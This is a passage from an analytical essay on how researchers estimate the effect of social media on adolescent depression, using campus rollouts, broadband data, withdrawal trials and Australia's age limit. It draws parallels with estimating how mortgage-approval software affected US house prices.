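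A second comparison, between students at the same college in the same survey wave, avoids much of this difficulty because it removes the effects of anything that influenced the whole college. In spring 2006, for example, a Harvard freshman had been exposed to Facebook for one full semester and a senior for more than three. Braghieri and colleagues again found worse mental health among students with longer exposure. In a related analysis, they estimate that five semesters of exposure raised the probability of a depression diagnosis by about 32 percent. These results are valid only if nothing else in those years was changing seniors' mental health relative to freshmen's.

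Facebook also does not seem to have simply made students more willing to admit to problems they already had. If it had, fewer students should have skipped the sensitive questions after it arrived, and more should have reported other stigmatised experiences, such as sexual assault, but neither happened. The harm was larger among students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. This fits the explanation Braghieri and colleagues favour, that Facebook made it easier for students to compare their social lives unfavourably with other people's.

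Facebook in 2004 had profiles and lists of friends, but no feed of content and no general photo sharing, and its users were college students. In Science News' *Social media harms teens’ mental health, mounting evidence shows. What now?*, the economist Scott Cunningham calls the campus study the "crown jewel" of the causal evidence, but adds that most people are worried about children of high-school age and younger. The study is fairly good evidence that a social network can worsen the mental health of a community of young people. But the figure of 0.085 comes from one early product and one age group, so there is no particular reason to expect the same number for Instagram in 2014 or TikTok now.

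### Broadband as a stand-in for social media

Later platforms, such as Instagram, did not open to one town or school at a time, so economists have looked for something that affected how much people used social media and did spread from place to place. Several chose high-speed internet, because photographs and videos loaded very slowly without it.

Churchill and Johnson (2026), in *Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S*, combined data on broadband access in American states with surveys of high-school students from 2009 to 2019. Adolescents in states with more access spent more time online. A one-standard-deviation increase in access was associated with a 9.3 to 16.5 percent increase in the number who had thought about suicide, with the strongest results for girls. If 16 students in 100 had such thoughts to begin with, this would mean roughly 1.5 to 2.6 more per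 100. Greater access was also associated with more cyberbullying and body dissatisfaction among girls, and with less sleep among boys.

Researchers have found similar patterns in Europe. Columbia Business School describes a study in which Donati, Durante, Zejcirovic and Sobbrio linked Italian hospital records to the dates when municipalities got broadband. Mental health diagnoses rose, particularly among people who were young when it arrived. Haidt and Rausch list studies from Germany, Spain and England with results in the same direction.

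These results are about broadband. Using them to blame social media means treating broadband as an instrument, like lenders' old ties to Freddie Mac. But broadband also brings online games, pornography, streaming and news, which can affect teenagers too. A boy who sleeps less because he plays games until two in the morning would add to the estimated harm even if he never used social media.

Broadband can also have benefits unrelated to social media. *Broadband Internet Access, Economic Growth, and Wellbeing* covers American counties between 2000 and 2008. A 10 percent increase in the share of residents with access reduced suicides by about 1 percent, probably because poverty and unemployment fell. This is the only study Haidt and Rausch found that contradicts the others.

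The contradiction may support the case against social media. Most teenagers had no social media account for much of 2000 to 2008, but most had one by the 2010s. If broadband helped people in the first period and harmed adolescents in the second, the way people used it must have changed, and social media is an obvious candidate. But the earlier study counted suicides in whole counties, while Churchill and Johnson asked adolescents about suicidal thoughts. Some of the difference may come from age, since unemployed adults gain more from a better local job market than adolescents do. A study that followed one age group through both periods, using the same outcome, would be a better test.

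State-level comparisons are also limited because there are only fifty states, and those that gained broadband fastest may have differed in other ways that affect teenagers. Churchill and Johnson's results make it more likely that something teenagers do online harms them, but don't by themselves show that social media is the cause.

### People who quit

Researchers can identify the cause with randomised experiments. They ask randomly chosen users to give up or cut down on social media for a period, and compare them with users who carry on as usual.

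Burnell and colleagues (2025) combined 32 such trials, with 5,544 participants in all. As Haidt and Rausch report, they found that cutting down reduced depression by 0.19, reduced anxiety by 0.28 and raised wellbeing by 0.22. These numbers are values of Hedges' g, which is

g = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.19 means that the average person who cut down was less depressed than about 57 percent of those who did not. Of the 16 trials with a clear measure of depression, 14 found a reduction.

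The psychologist Chris Ferguson had earlier combined 27 studies and reached a different conclusion. His average effect was 0.088, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197, and he wrote that the findings "undermine causal claims" about cutting down on social media. Haidt and Rausch object that he combined studies that should not have been grouped together. Some did not test a reduction in social media use, and others lasted only a day or two, when people who stop may be irritable and miss their phones.

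Averaging very different trials can hide an effect in each. When other researchers divided Ferguson's studies by length, they found that breaks of under a week worsened mental health by 0.175, while longer ones improved it by 0.156. An equal mix of the two would average almost zero. Restricting the dataset to symptoms such as anxiety and depression gave an average effect of 0.22.

However, 27 studies can be divided in many ways, and somebody who tries enough of them will find one that gives a clear result. The split at one week has a plausible reason, but the researchers made it after Ferguson had published. The reversal would be more convincing if it also appeared in new trials designed to last different lengths of time.

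The two meta-analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ferguson's interval includes zero, but it also includes 0.19, the effect Burnell and colleagues found for depression, so his data cannot rule that effect out. Together, the meta-analyses suggest that a break of more than a week has a small average benefit, though its size is uncertain.

Participants know whether they have quit, which is harder to correct for. Someone who has read for years that Instagram is bad for teenagers may expect to feel better after quitting, and so report feeling better. Braghieri and colleagues add that payment can itself improve people's mood, and that volunteers for such studies are unusual. The main sample in a 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues included only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 to leave it for a month. This excluded anyone who depended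 on Facebook too heavily to leave for that price.

Meta raised the same objection to its own research. In 2020 it ran an experiment with the measurement company Nielsen, called Project Mercury, which asked randomly selected users to deactivate Facebook for a week. According to Meta's summary, which became public in November 2025 among documents from a lawsuit by American school districts, people who stopped using Facebook reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta called off further work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative" about the company.

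That criticism is reasonable, but it applies to nearly every withdrawal experiment and would not have prevented Meta from running a better one. It also does not easily explain the reversal at one week. If participants were only repeating what they had read in the newspapers, they should also have reported feeling better after two days. The campus study avoids the problem because its students answered a general health survey, and there was not yet much of a media narrative about Facebook.

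Even a perfect withdrawal experiment would measure only the harm that a few weeks away can undo. If years of poor sleep and constant comparison with others have made a girl depressed, she may still be depressed after three weeks offline. Also, many participants are adults. In one trial Haidt and Rausch consider especially important, 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 either limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks or carried on as before. Those who cut down became less depressed and anxious, but even the youngest were older than the ages most of the argument is about.

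### When one person leaves, and when everyone does

One of the main limitations of "detox" experiments is that participants' peers keep using social media, according to Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*. For example, a girl who deletes Instagram for a month still goes to a school where everyone else is on it. She misses the group chat, and her friends still compare themselves with what they saw on Instagram the night before.

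The difference can be written down. Let W(me, others) be how well off a person is, depending on whether they and their peers are on the platform. A withdrawal experiment measures

W(out, in) − W(in, in).

Taking the platform away from everybody would change the person's wellbeing by

W(out, out) − W(in, in) = [W(out, in) − W(in, in)] + [W(out, out) − W(out, in)].

The experiment measures the first bracket. The second is a spillover, the effect that everyone else leaving has on someone who is already off the platform. Experiments in which people quit individually cannot measure it, however many participants they have, because the participants' peers stay on the platform.

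In a study by Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), students wanted an average of about $59 a month to give up TikTok alone, but would have paid to give it up along with most of their campus. Their answers suggest that the second term, the spillover, can be large. W(in, in) − W(out, in) was worth about $59, yet W(out, out) was higher than W(in, in), so the spillover must have been worth more than $59. The answers for Instagram showed the same reversal, with students wanting $47 to give it up alone. The study also found that 58 percent of students said they would prefer a world without Instagram, and 57 percent one without TikTok.

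Haidt and Rausch use the term "product trap" for this situation, in which people use a product mainly because others do, and would be happier if nobody did. Someone in this trap can use an app for hours every day and still wish it had never existed, so high usage is poor evidence of benefit. But the dollar amounts measure what students want, which may differ from what makes them depressed. For example, a student might pay to escape TikTok only because it wastes time.

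Mental health data give less support for a large spillover. Some of the available estimates are:

| Evidence | Who changed their use | What peers did | Estimated harm from use, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues, all mental health questions | Most of a campus joined | Joined too | 0.085 |
| The same, severe depression only | Most of a campus joined | Joined too | 0.07 |
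| Allcott and colleagues, 2020, feeling depressed | Individuals left for a month | Stayed | 0.09 |
| Ferguson, mixed outcomes | Individuals mostly cut down | Stayed | 0.088 |
| Burnell and colleagues, depression | Individuals cut down | Stayed | 0.19 |

If spillovers added much to the harm, the campus estimates should be clearly larger than those from withdrawal experiments, and they aren't. Braghieri and colleagues note that their estimate for depression is close to that of Allcott and colleagues, which would fit an effect that comes mainly from a person's own use. They also warn against reading much into this, because the studies cover different people and years. The campus estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.033, so it's compatible with a spillover almost as large as the direct effect, or with none.

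Spillovers could make experiments on individuals understate or overstate a platform's effect on a generation. A person who quits alone loses touch with friends, which may cancel part of the benefit, but may also enjoy the quiet while friends pass on any important news. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to remove the platform from whole friendship groups or schools chosen at random, and compare them with schools where only a few pupils quit.

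### Correlations and the choice of analysis

Most research on social media and mental health correlates teenagers' reports of how much they use social media with their reports of how they feel, rather than using rollouts or withdrawal experiments. The results depend heavily on the analyst's choices. For example, three measures of wellbeing, four measures of technology use and five sets of control variables give 60 possible regressions, and a researcher can defend almost any of them.

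Orben and Przybylski (2019) used specification curve analysis, which runs a very large number of combinations of analytical choices and looks at all the results together. They applied it to three surveys covering more than 355,000 teenagers. According to Science News, they found that digital technology use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, by about as much as eating potatoes was.

Haidt and Rausch reply that the result is small because it combines social media with television and computer games, girls with boys, and depression with many other aspects of wellbeing. A reanalysis of the same surveys that looked only at social media, girls and symptoms of anxiety and depression found much larger associations. Hancock and colleagues' review of 226 studies shows the same pattern, with correlations of 0.01 for overall wellbeing, 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety.

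A specification curve guards against a researcher picking the most dramatic regression, but it gives no extra weight to the regressions that match the hypothesis. If the claim is that social media makes girls depressed, an analysis of boys watching television does not test it. But a critic who already knows which subgroup has the largest association can always say the hypothesis was about that subgroup all along. Later work by Orben, Przybylski and others gives some independent reason to look at particular groups. Among 17,400 young people, they found that social media use predicted lower life satisfaction mainly at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, and again around 19 for both.

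A small correlation can accompany a large difference between light and heavy users. In a British survey of 14-year-olds, girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. The correlation can still be small because most girls fall between these extremes and their levels of depression vary for many other reasons.

None of this evidence shows whether social media use or depression came first. Studies that follow the same adolescents over time mostly find that heavier use predicts later depression, and some also find that depression predicts later use. Even when the order is known, something else could cause both, such as a divorce that leads a child to stay in her room with her phone and makes her depressed a year later.

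### How two official reviews reached different conclusions

In May 2023, the US Surgeon General issued an advisory calling for urgent action and stronger limits on children's access to social media. In December 2023, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level, and warned against strict age limits.

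Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski traced the sources of both reports and of two advisories by the American Psychological Association. Of the 617 journal articles these documents cited, only four (less than 1 percent) appeared in all three organisations' lists, and another 20 appeared in two.

The 1 percent figure makes the overlap look smaller than it was, because the Surgeon General cited only 64 journal articles while the National Academies cited 527. Even if the other two organisations had cited all 64, the shared portion would have been only about 10 percent. Four shared articles out of 64 is still strikingly low for reports on the same question written within about a year of each other.

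The organisations cited different studies but similar kinds of research, so their choice of studies does not explain their different conclusions very well. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found no significant differences between the organisations in the methods, platforms or health outcomes of the studies cited. Only about 17 percent of the cited articles on social media used a method that could plausibly support a causal claim. The National Academies reported contrary findings and limitations more consistently. The Surgeon General, by contrast, cited a study as evidence that self-harm content can normalise self-harm, but left out its finding that the online communities were often supportive and encouraged people to seek treatment.

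Przybylski co-authored the potato comparison and so has a position in this dispute, but anyone can check the two reports' central statements. The Surgeon General said there was not enough evidence to conclude that social media is sufficiently safe, and the National Academies said there was not enough to conclude that it harms the population's health. These statements do not contradict each other, because both are true if the evidence is weak. The two bodies differed mainly about who should have to prove their case, and citing more of the same studies would not have settled that.

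Haidt and Rausch are unusually explicit about this choice. They ask readers to decide whether social media is probably safe or probably not, and argue that wrongly keeping children off it until 16 would do much less harm than wrongly letting them on. That may be a good argument for an age limit, but it doesn't help establish how much of the past harm was due to social media, because the consequences of a wrong decision are not evidence about what happened in 2012.

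### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia has come closest to removing social media from a whole generation at once. Since 10 December 2025, major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. If the platforms complied, researchers could observe something like W(out, out), which no withdrawal experiment can measure.

Most children have so far kept using the restricted platforms. *Early days, early insights* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, follows 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the rule took effect to about three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but the share who had used one in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Among children who still had accounts, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

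Most of the children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, but this is almost no evidence about whether social media had been harming them. If 4.4 percent of children stopped using it, and each child's depression fell by the 0.19 standard deviations that Burnell and colleagues found, the average for all children would improve by less than 0.01 standard deviations. With 803 children, the standard error would be around 0.03 standard deviations even if each child's two answers were fairly similar, so the survey could not have detected the benefit expected from the withdrawal experiments.

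Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, studied social media use rather than wellbeing. They surveyed 408 adolescents before the age limit took effect and three months after. According to the Australian finance site Switzer, they used adolescents just over the age limit as a comparison group for those just under it. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use was stable at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The study found "insufficient evidence" of any substantial early effect on use.

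Comparing teenagers on either side of the age limit removes the effect of school holidays and anything else that affected all teenagers that summer, which eSafety's before-and-after comparison cannot do. But it also removes part of the collective effect. If a sixteen-year-old girl's fifteen-year-old friends leave social media, her own social life changes, even though she is counted as unaffected.

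The first signs of a collective effect are in what children believe about each other. In eSafety's survey, the share who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. These beliefs help keep people in a product trap, and they changed more than actual use did. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) announced that most parents and children in its own survey reported positive outcomes for children's mental health, but in eSafety's survey, 65.4 percent of children thought the law had not affected them at all. Neither result is a good measure of the law's effect on depression, because people's answers may depend on whether they support or resent the law.

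eSafety plans to survey larger samples through the end of 2027, and to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. That brings back the problem of choice, because a child who lies about her age to stay on Instagram probably differs from one who doesn't bother. The platforms' slowness could help here. If they checked some children months before others for reasons unrelated to how those children were feeling, researchers could compare the two groups much as Braghieri and colleagues compared campuses. They would need to know how each platform decided whom to check first.

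## From a measured effect to a share of the national change

Suppose eSafety manages to measure how much losing an account improves a child's mental health. To work out how much of the rise in adolescent depression since the early 2010s came from social media, researchers would also need to know how many adolescents used it, whether it affected them all equally, and how large the rise was. To get from a measured effect to a share of a national change, researchers use a formula from epidemiology, extrapolate from the people or places they studied, or simulate a whole economy.

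### The attributable fraction

The attributable fraction is the share of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure. If p is the share of people exposed and RR is the relative risk,

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)).

In the British survey of 14-year-olds, the relative risk of depression for girls who were heavy users of social media was 2.65. Haidt and Rausch report that these heavy users made up about a quarter of all girls. In a group of 4,000 girls, then, 1,000 would be heavy users, and we can count the other 3,000 as unexposed. If 10 percent of the unexposed girls are depressed, there are 300 cases among them. The rate among heavy users is 26.5 percent, which gives 265 cases, but at the unexposed girls' rate there would have been 100. Heavy use therefore accounts for 165 of the 565 cases, or 29 percent. The formula gives the same answer,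 because 0.25 × 1.65 is about 0.41, and 0.41 / 1.41 is 0.29.

This is correct only if heavy use caused the whole difference between the two groups. If half of the excess risk arose because unhappy girls spend more time online, the relative risk due to social media is 1.825 rather than 2.65, and the attributable fraction falls to 17 percent.

| Heavy users, percent of population | Relative risk | Attributable fraction, percent |
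|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.65 | 29 |
| 25 | 1.825 | 17 |
| 25 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 14 |

The last row keeps the original risk but has only as many heavy users as there were among the boys in the survey.

Counting everyone else as unexposed, on the other hand, could make the estimate too low. Many of the 3,000 girls spent between one and five hours a day on social media, and if that harmed them too, the calculation misses it. Suppose half of all girls were moderate users with a relative risk of 1.5. They would add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the 0.41, and the attributable fraction would be 40 percent. The counterfactual baseline would also change, from a world in which the heaviest users cut down to one in which every girl spends less than an hour a day on social media.

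Haidt and Rausch also cite a meta-analysis in which the odds of depression rose by about 13 percent for each extra daily hour of use. They calculate that average use in the United States, about five hours a day, is associated with a risk over 50 percent higher than the risk at little or no use. If every adolescent were an average user, p would be 1 and the attributable fraction would be at least a third. This is close to 29 percent, but both figures come from correlations and could be too high for the same reason, so their agreement adds little support.

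Explaining a historical trend requires converting an attributable fraction, which is a share of cases, into a share of the rise in cases. Suppose that depression among girls rises from 13 to 20 percent and that no girl was a heavy user at the start. *Small correlations can drive large increases in teen depression* (Said, 2022) describes roughly this increase since 2005 in major depressive episodes among American teenagers. If heavy use caused 29 percent of the later cases, it accounts for 5.8 of the 7 extra percentage points, or more than four-fifths of the rise. An attributable fraction of 17 percent would account for about half of the rise, and one of 5 percent for about a seventh.

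These figures combine British risks with American rates, so they only illustrate the arithmetic. They still show why people can look at the same survey and disagree widely about the past. When a harm was already common, a modest share of all cases can account for most of the increase, and any error in the relative risk is magnified in the estimated share of the increase. That share can even exceed 100 percent if other changes were reducing depression at the same time.

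### From a few lenders to the whole country

The attributable fraction applies to cases of a disease, not to house prices, so Johnson and Tzur-Ilan extrapolate from their local estimates instead. By 1996, each extra 4.4 percentage points of the market held by Loan Prospector's first users had raised prices by about 1.8 percent, or roughly 0.4 percent per point. In 2001, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae reported that lenders were using one of their systems for just over 60 percent of loans. Multiplying 0.4 by 60 gives a national price increase of about 24 percent.

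Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's own figure is 16 percent between 1993 and 2005. It is lower mainly because they correct for which ZIP codes have good price data back to 1990. Those ZIP codes tend to be urban and expensive, and prices there may respond more to extra demand. They therefore let the effect vary with how easily builders can add houses, sort the country's ZIP codes into ten groups on that measure, and average across all homes. They put places without a measure in the group with the smallest effect. A correction of this size seems reasonable, because the estimated effect shrank by about 25 percent when they switched to census data on home values, which cover more places, and by about 45 percent in their broadest sample.

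The calculation also depends on several assumptions about what happened after 1996:

- Later adopters affected prices as much as the first users did.
- The effect of each adoption grew for three years and then stopped.
- Fannie Mae's software had no effect before 1997 and the same effect as Freddie Mac's from then on.
- Usage stayed flat after 2000.
- Lenders could find enough money for the extra loans without having to charge higher interest rates.

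The three-year cap probably makes the estimate too low, because the price gap between more and less exposed places kept widening after 1996. The cap also means that the software's slow spread does not change the 16 percent estimate. The calculation includes no adoptions after 2000, so by 2005 every adoption is at least five years old and has had its full effect. Gradual adoption does affect when prices rose, which is what Johnson and Tzur-Ilan dispute with Foote and colleagues.

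The assumption about later adopters could err in either direction. The lenders in the pilot may have been unusually keen to make larger loans, but those that joined in 1998 got software that was about to accept high debt-to-income ratios much more widely. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also have to extrapolate a long way. They found a roughly straight-line relationship across the few points by which ZIP codes typically differed in exposure, and they extend that line to about 60 points.

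Double counting is a more serious problem. If the first users' competitors loosened their standards to keep customers, the 0.4 percent per point already includes the effect of that response. When those competitors later adopt the software, the extrapolation counts their contribution again. For example, if each point of lending by the first users led competitors to loosen standards on a point of their own lending, the national figure would be double the correct one.

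The supply of money matters because a limited supply can shrink the national effect without changing the local comparison. If investors have only a fixed amount to lend, looser rules make borrowers compete for it, and mortgage rates rise across the country. House prices would still rise faster where lenders used Loan Prospector, but higher rates would hold them down everywhere. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that funds seem to have become more plentiful during the boom, and that investors around the world wanted to buy securities backed by Freddie Mac's and Fannie Mae's mortgages. That makes it plausible to assume that the supply of money could grow with demand in the 2000s, but it also means that the software could not have had an effect of this size without those investors.

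American house prices roughly doubled between 1993 and 2005, before adjusting for inflation. If the software made prices 16 percent higher than they would have been, then without it they would have risen by 72 percent instead of 100, a difference of 28 percentage points. Dividing 16 by 100 gives a smaller share, about a sixth, because it ignores that the effects multiply. Either way, the software matters but most of the growth has other causes. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan urge care with the size of their estimate, and given the risk of double counting, it seems better to treat 16 percent as a sign that the effect could have been large than as a measurement.

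### Small shifts and many cases

Haidt and Rausch extrapolate from the withdrawal trials. They use the Warwick–Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale, a questionnaire on which scores in national samples follow a bell curve with a mean near 51 and a standard deviation near 7. A score below 41 indicates probable clinical depression. The cutoff is 10 points, or 1.43 standard deviations, below the mean. If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its mean, the share of people below the cutoff is

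Φ(−1.43) = 7.7 percent.

In the trials that Burnell and colleagues combined, cutting down on social media raised wellbeing by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. If everybody's score rises by that much, the cutoff is 1.65 standard deviations below the new mean, and the share below it is

Φ(−1.43 − 0.22) = 5.0 percent.

The rate falls from 7.7 to 5.0 percent, which is about 35 percent fewer cases. If everyone then goes back to their old habits, the rate rises by about half. Ferguson's much smaller average effect of 0.088 would reduce the rate to 6.5 percent. Ferguson thought this estimate undermined the causal claim, but if it were real and applied to everyone, about 16 percent of cases, or one in six, would be avoidable.

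A small shift can have such a large effect because many people score just below the cutoff. The relative change is largest when the condition is rare. If 25 percent of people had met the cutoff instead of 7.7 percent, a shift of 0.22 would have reduced the number of cases by 26 percent rather than 35 percent.

Said makes a similar calculation from a correlation of −0.17 between girls' social media use and their wellbeing. Said assumes that girls use social media for an average of two hours a day, that wellbeing falls in a straight line as use increases, and that girls become depressed when their wellbeing drops below a threshold. The correlation reflects only differences between heavier and lighter users, but the arrival of social media moved the average girl from no use to two hours a day. If the correlation is entirely causal, that change lowers average wellbeing by about a quarter of a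 standard deviation and raises depression from 13 to 19 percent, which is nearly all of the observed increase.

Said wanted to answer researchers who thought such small correlations could not matter in practice, and the model does that well. But Said assumes that the correlation is causal, so the model is not evidence that social media caused the increase. Said also notes that errors in diagnosing depression would weaken the predicted effect, and effects spreading between friends would strengthen it.

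Both calculations depend on how the harm is distributed. Haidt and Rausch's figure of one-third requires everyone's wellbeing to improve by the same amount. If only people who already scored above 51 felt better, the average could rise by 0.22 without anybody crossing the cutoff. If people with low scores improved most, the number of cases could fall by more than a third, even though the average from a trial would be the same.

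There is some evidence that social media affects vulnerable people more. Braghieri and colleagues predicted each student's risk of mental illness from characteristics such as age, sex and race, and found that Facebook's arrival tended to worsen symptoms more among students at higher risk. Its effect on the use of services such as therapy and antidepressants was four times as large in the highest-risk fifth of students as in the lowest. This suggests that assuming a uniform shift may understate the number of new cases. But the campus data also hint that it may overstate the number. A uniform shift of 0.085 standard deviations would raise the share of students with depression from 25 to almost 28 percent, slightly more than the 27 percent that Braghieri and colleagues estimated from students' individual answers.

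The trials also don't show how long the improvement lasts. People who cut down for three weeks might feel better only until they find something else to worry about, or they might keep improving as they sleep more and see more of their friends. Haidt and Rausch expect short trials to understate lasting harm, because the brain changes quickly during puberty. That is possible, but no trial lasting years has shown it. They also point out that childhood maltreatment raises the risk of depression by the equivalent of 0.22 standard deviations. This matches the 0.22 from the trials, but the maltreatment figure is about the risk of a disorder, while the trials measured how people felt after a few weeks.

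Haidt and Rausch estimate direct harms by multiplying a rate by a population. They estimate that 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 use social media. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch apply this rate to all 39 million and get 5.7 million adolescents a week, although 13 percent of 39 million is about 5.1 million. The larger problem is that the rate covers only Instagram users aged 13 to 15, while the 39 million include ten-year-olds, nineteen-year-olds and people who never use Instagram.

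Even with a correct count of victims, researchers could not calculate the change in national mental health. They would also need to know how many victims become depressed as a result, and how many would have suffered similar harassment at school or in the street if the platforms had not existed.

### Facebook's share of the rise among students

Braghieri and colleagues are unusual in directly calculating a share of the historical rise. They estimate that Facebook's arrival raised the proportion of students who had been severely depressed at least once in the past year by 2.96 percentage points. Between 2000 and 2019, that proportion rose by about 12.15 points, adjusted for a 2008 change in the survey's wording. The estimated effect is 24 percent of that rise.

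This figure rests on three assumptions that they call strong: students' use of Facebook did not change much after 2004 and 2005, its effect stayed the same, and the harm does not build up with longer use. Their results cast doubt on the third, since students with longer exposure had worse mental health. In *Caution*, an announcement by Braghieri's university, Todesco reports that Facebook caused "almost a quarter" of the increase but does not mention the assumptions.

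The figure is also imprecise. The standard error of the study's main estimate is almost 40 percent of the estimate. If the estimate for severe depression is about as uncertain, Facebook's share could be anywhere from about 6 to 43 percent, even if all the assumptions hold.

If, as assumed, nearly all students were using Facebook soon after it arrived and its effect was constant, the whole 2.96 points should have appeared by about 2006. But the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018, and a constant effect already present in 2006 cannot explain that increase. Social media could still have caused it if the platforms became more harmful, reached people at younger ages, or did harm that accumulated, but then the 24 percent would no longer apply.

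### Effects common to every place

The problem with the supply of funds is an example of a general limit on comparisons between places. Let x(z) be the exposure of place z to a technology and X the average exposure of the whole country. The change in the outcome in place z is

ΔY(z) = a + b · x(z) + c · X + e(z),

where a is the effect of everything else that happened nationally and e(z) is the effect of other local events. The term c · X is the part of the technology's effect that reaches every place equally, however much the people there use it. The difference between two places is

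ΔY(1) − ΔY(2) = b · [x(1) − x(2)] + e(1) − e(2).

Comparing places cancels out the national events in a, which is the main reason for doing it, but it also cancels out c · X. The technology's full effect on the country is (b + c) · X, so a researcher who multiplies the local effect b by national exposure X gets only b · X. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

Suppose a comparison of towns implies that mortgage software raised house prices by 12 percent nationally. If the extra borrowing also raised interest rates, which lowered prices everywhere by 5 percentage points, the true effect was 7 percent. If price rises in the first towns instead persuaded buyers nationwide that houses were a good investment, which added 5 points everywhere, the true effect was 17 percent. The difference between the towns is the same in both cases, so data on more towns would not distinguish them.

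Braghieri and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it rules out changes that affected all students similarly, such as a recession. For the same reason, it would miss any harm that Facebook did at every college at once. In spring 2005, for example, a student at a college without Facebook might already have been losing touch with old school friends who used it at other colleges. The comparison between colleges would count her as unexposed and so understate the harm.

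This limit matters most for the technologies people worry about most, because those spread quickly and change what everybody does. Once a platform has opened to everyone, exposure differs mostly because some people choose to use it more than others. Comparing countries can reveal effects shared by everyone in a country, but there are few countries to compare, they differ in many other ways, and effects that cross borders still cancel out of the comparison.

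*Do Credit Conditions Move House Prices?* (Greenwald and Guren, 2024) makes the same point about research on the housing boom. Natural experiments have shown that credit affects local prices, but turning those results into a national effect is not straightforward. To estimate the missing term, economists need a theory of how the whole economy responds.

### Opposite answers from simulations of the housing boom

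A structural model is a set of equations for how households, lenders and landlords make decisions, with prices that adjust until supply equals demand. Economists choose the model's parameters to match real data, then simulate the boom twice, once with the change in lending standards and once without it. The difference between the two simulations is the model's estimate of how credit affected the whole country, including interest rates and rents if the model has equations for them.

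Models of the 2000s have given opposite results. The economist Daniel Greenwald told the American Economic Association that ten years after the crash, researchers still did not know whether credit had driven it.

In a draft of *The Mortgage Credit Channel of Macroeconomic Transmission*, Greenwald modelled borrowers who face one limit on loan size relative to the house's value and another on payments relative to income. Loosening the payment limit produced 38 percent of the observed rise in the ratio of home prices to rents. Loosening the loan-size limit produced a much smaller boom. According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, the 2018 version raises the payment limit from 36 to 58 percent of income, and the price-to-rent ratio rises 17 percent by early 2006. They note that this is close to their own figure of 16 percent.

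In *The Housing Boom and Bust*, Kaplan, Mitman and Villante (2020) found that looser credit had almost no effect on house prices. They simulated an economy in which incomes rise, credit loosens, and everyone comes to expect stronger future demand for housing. The change in expectations accounts for most of the boom in prices. Looser credit is still needed to explain why more people became homeowners and why so many later lost their homes, because with optimistic expectations alone, homeownership in the model falls during the boom.

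Greenwald and Guren trace the disagreement mainly to what landlords do when more tenants can get a mortgage. Imagine a town with 100 identical houses, 65 owned by the people who live in them and 35 by landlords. Lenders relax their rules, and five tenants who could not get a mortgage now can.

Suppose first that landlords will sell any number of houses at a price equal to the value of the future rent. The five tenants buy houses from them, perhaps the ones they were renting. Seventy families now own their homes, but the town needs no more houses than before, and the price does not change. This is roughly what happens in Kaplan and colleagues' model, where people who cannot afford to buy the house they want rent one of similar size.

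Now suppose that no rented homes can become owner-occupied, perhaps because they are all flats in large blocks. Seventy families want to own, but there are only 65 houses to buy, so they bid against each other until five give up. The price rises and the number of owners stays the same. Models without a rental market, including Greenwald's 2018 model, work like this.

Real housing markets lie somewhere in between, and Greenwald and Guren measured where. When credit loosens for reasons unrelated to local housing, the price-to-rent ratio should rise a lot relative to homeownership if landlords rarely sell, and very little if they sell freely. They used three natural experiments. The first used changes in the largest mortgage that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae could buy, which mattered more in some cities than in others. The second used a federal regulator's 2004 decision to exempt national banks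 from state laws against predatory lending. The third used the rapid growth of private mortgage securities, which affected cities differently depending on how their banks raised money. In their preferred estimates, the price-to-rent ratio responded at least 3.8 times as strongly as homeownership did, which suggests that landlords do not readily sell.

They then built a model that could represent both extremes and the cases between them, and fitted it to these estimates. The actual price-to-rent ratio rose by 51.5 percent between the start of 1998 and its peak. The table shows what percentage of that rise each version of the model reproduces.

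| What landlords do | Looser lending standards only | Looser standards and lower mortgage rates |
|---|---|---|
| Sell freely at the value of future rent | −2 | 2 |
| Sell as reluctantly as the natural experiments suggest | 32 | 70 |
| Never sell to households | 36 | 77 |

Changing this one assumption raises the share of the boom explained by looser credit standards from zero to about a third. The estimated version is close to the bottom row. Even at the lower end of the range that Greenwald and Guren consider compatible with their data, the share is 22 percent.

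Foote and colleagues' finding that many homes went from rented to owner-occupied in the late 1990s does not necessarily contradict this. The model depends on how much prices had to rise to persuade landlords to sell, which the number of homes that switched does not show. The two findings also concern partly different years.

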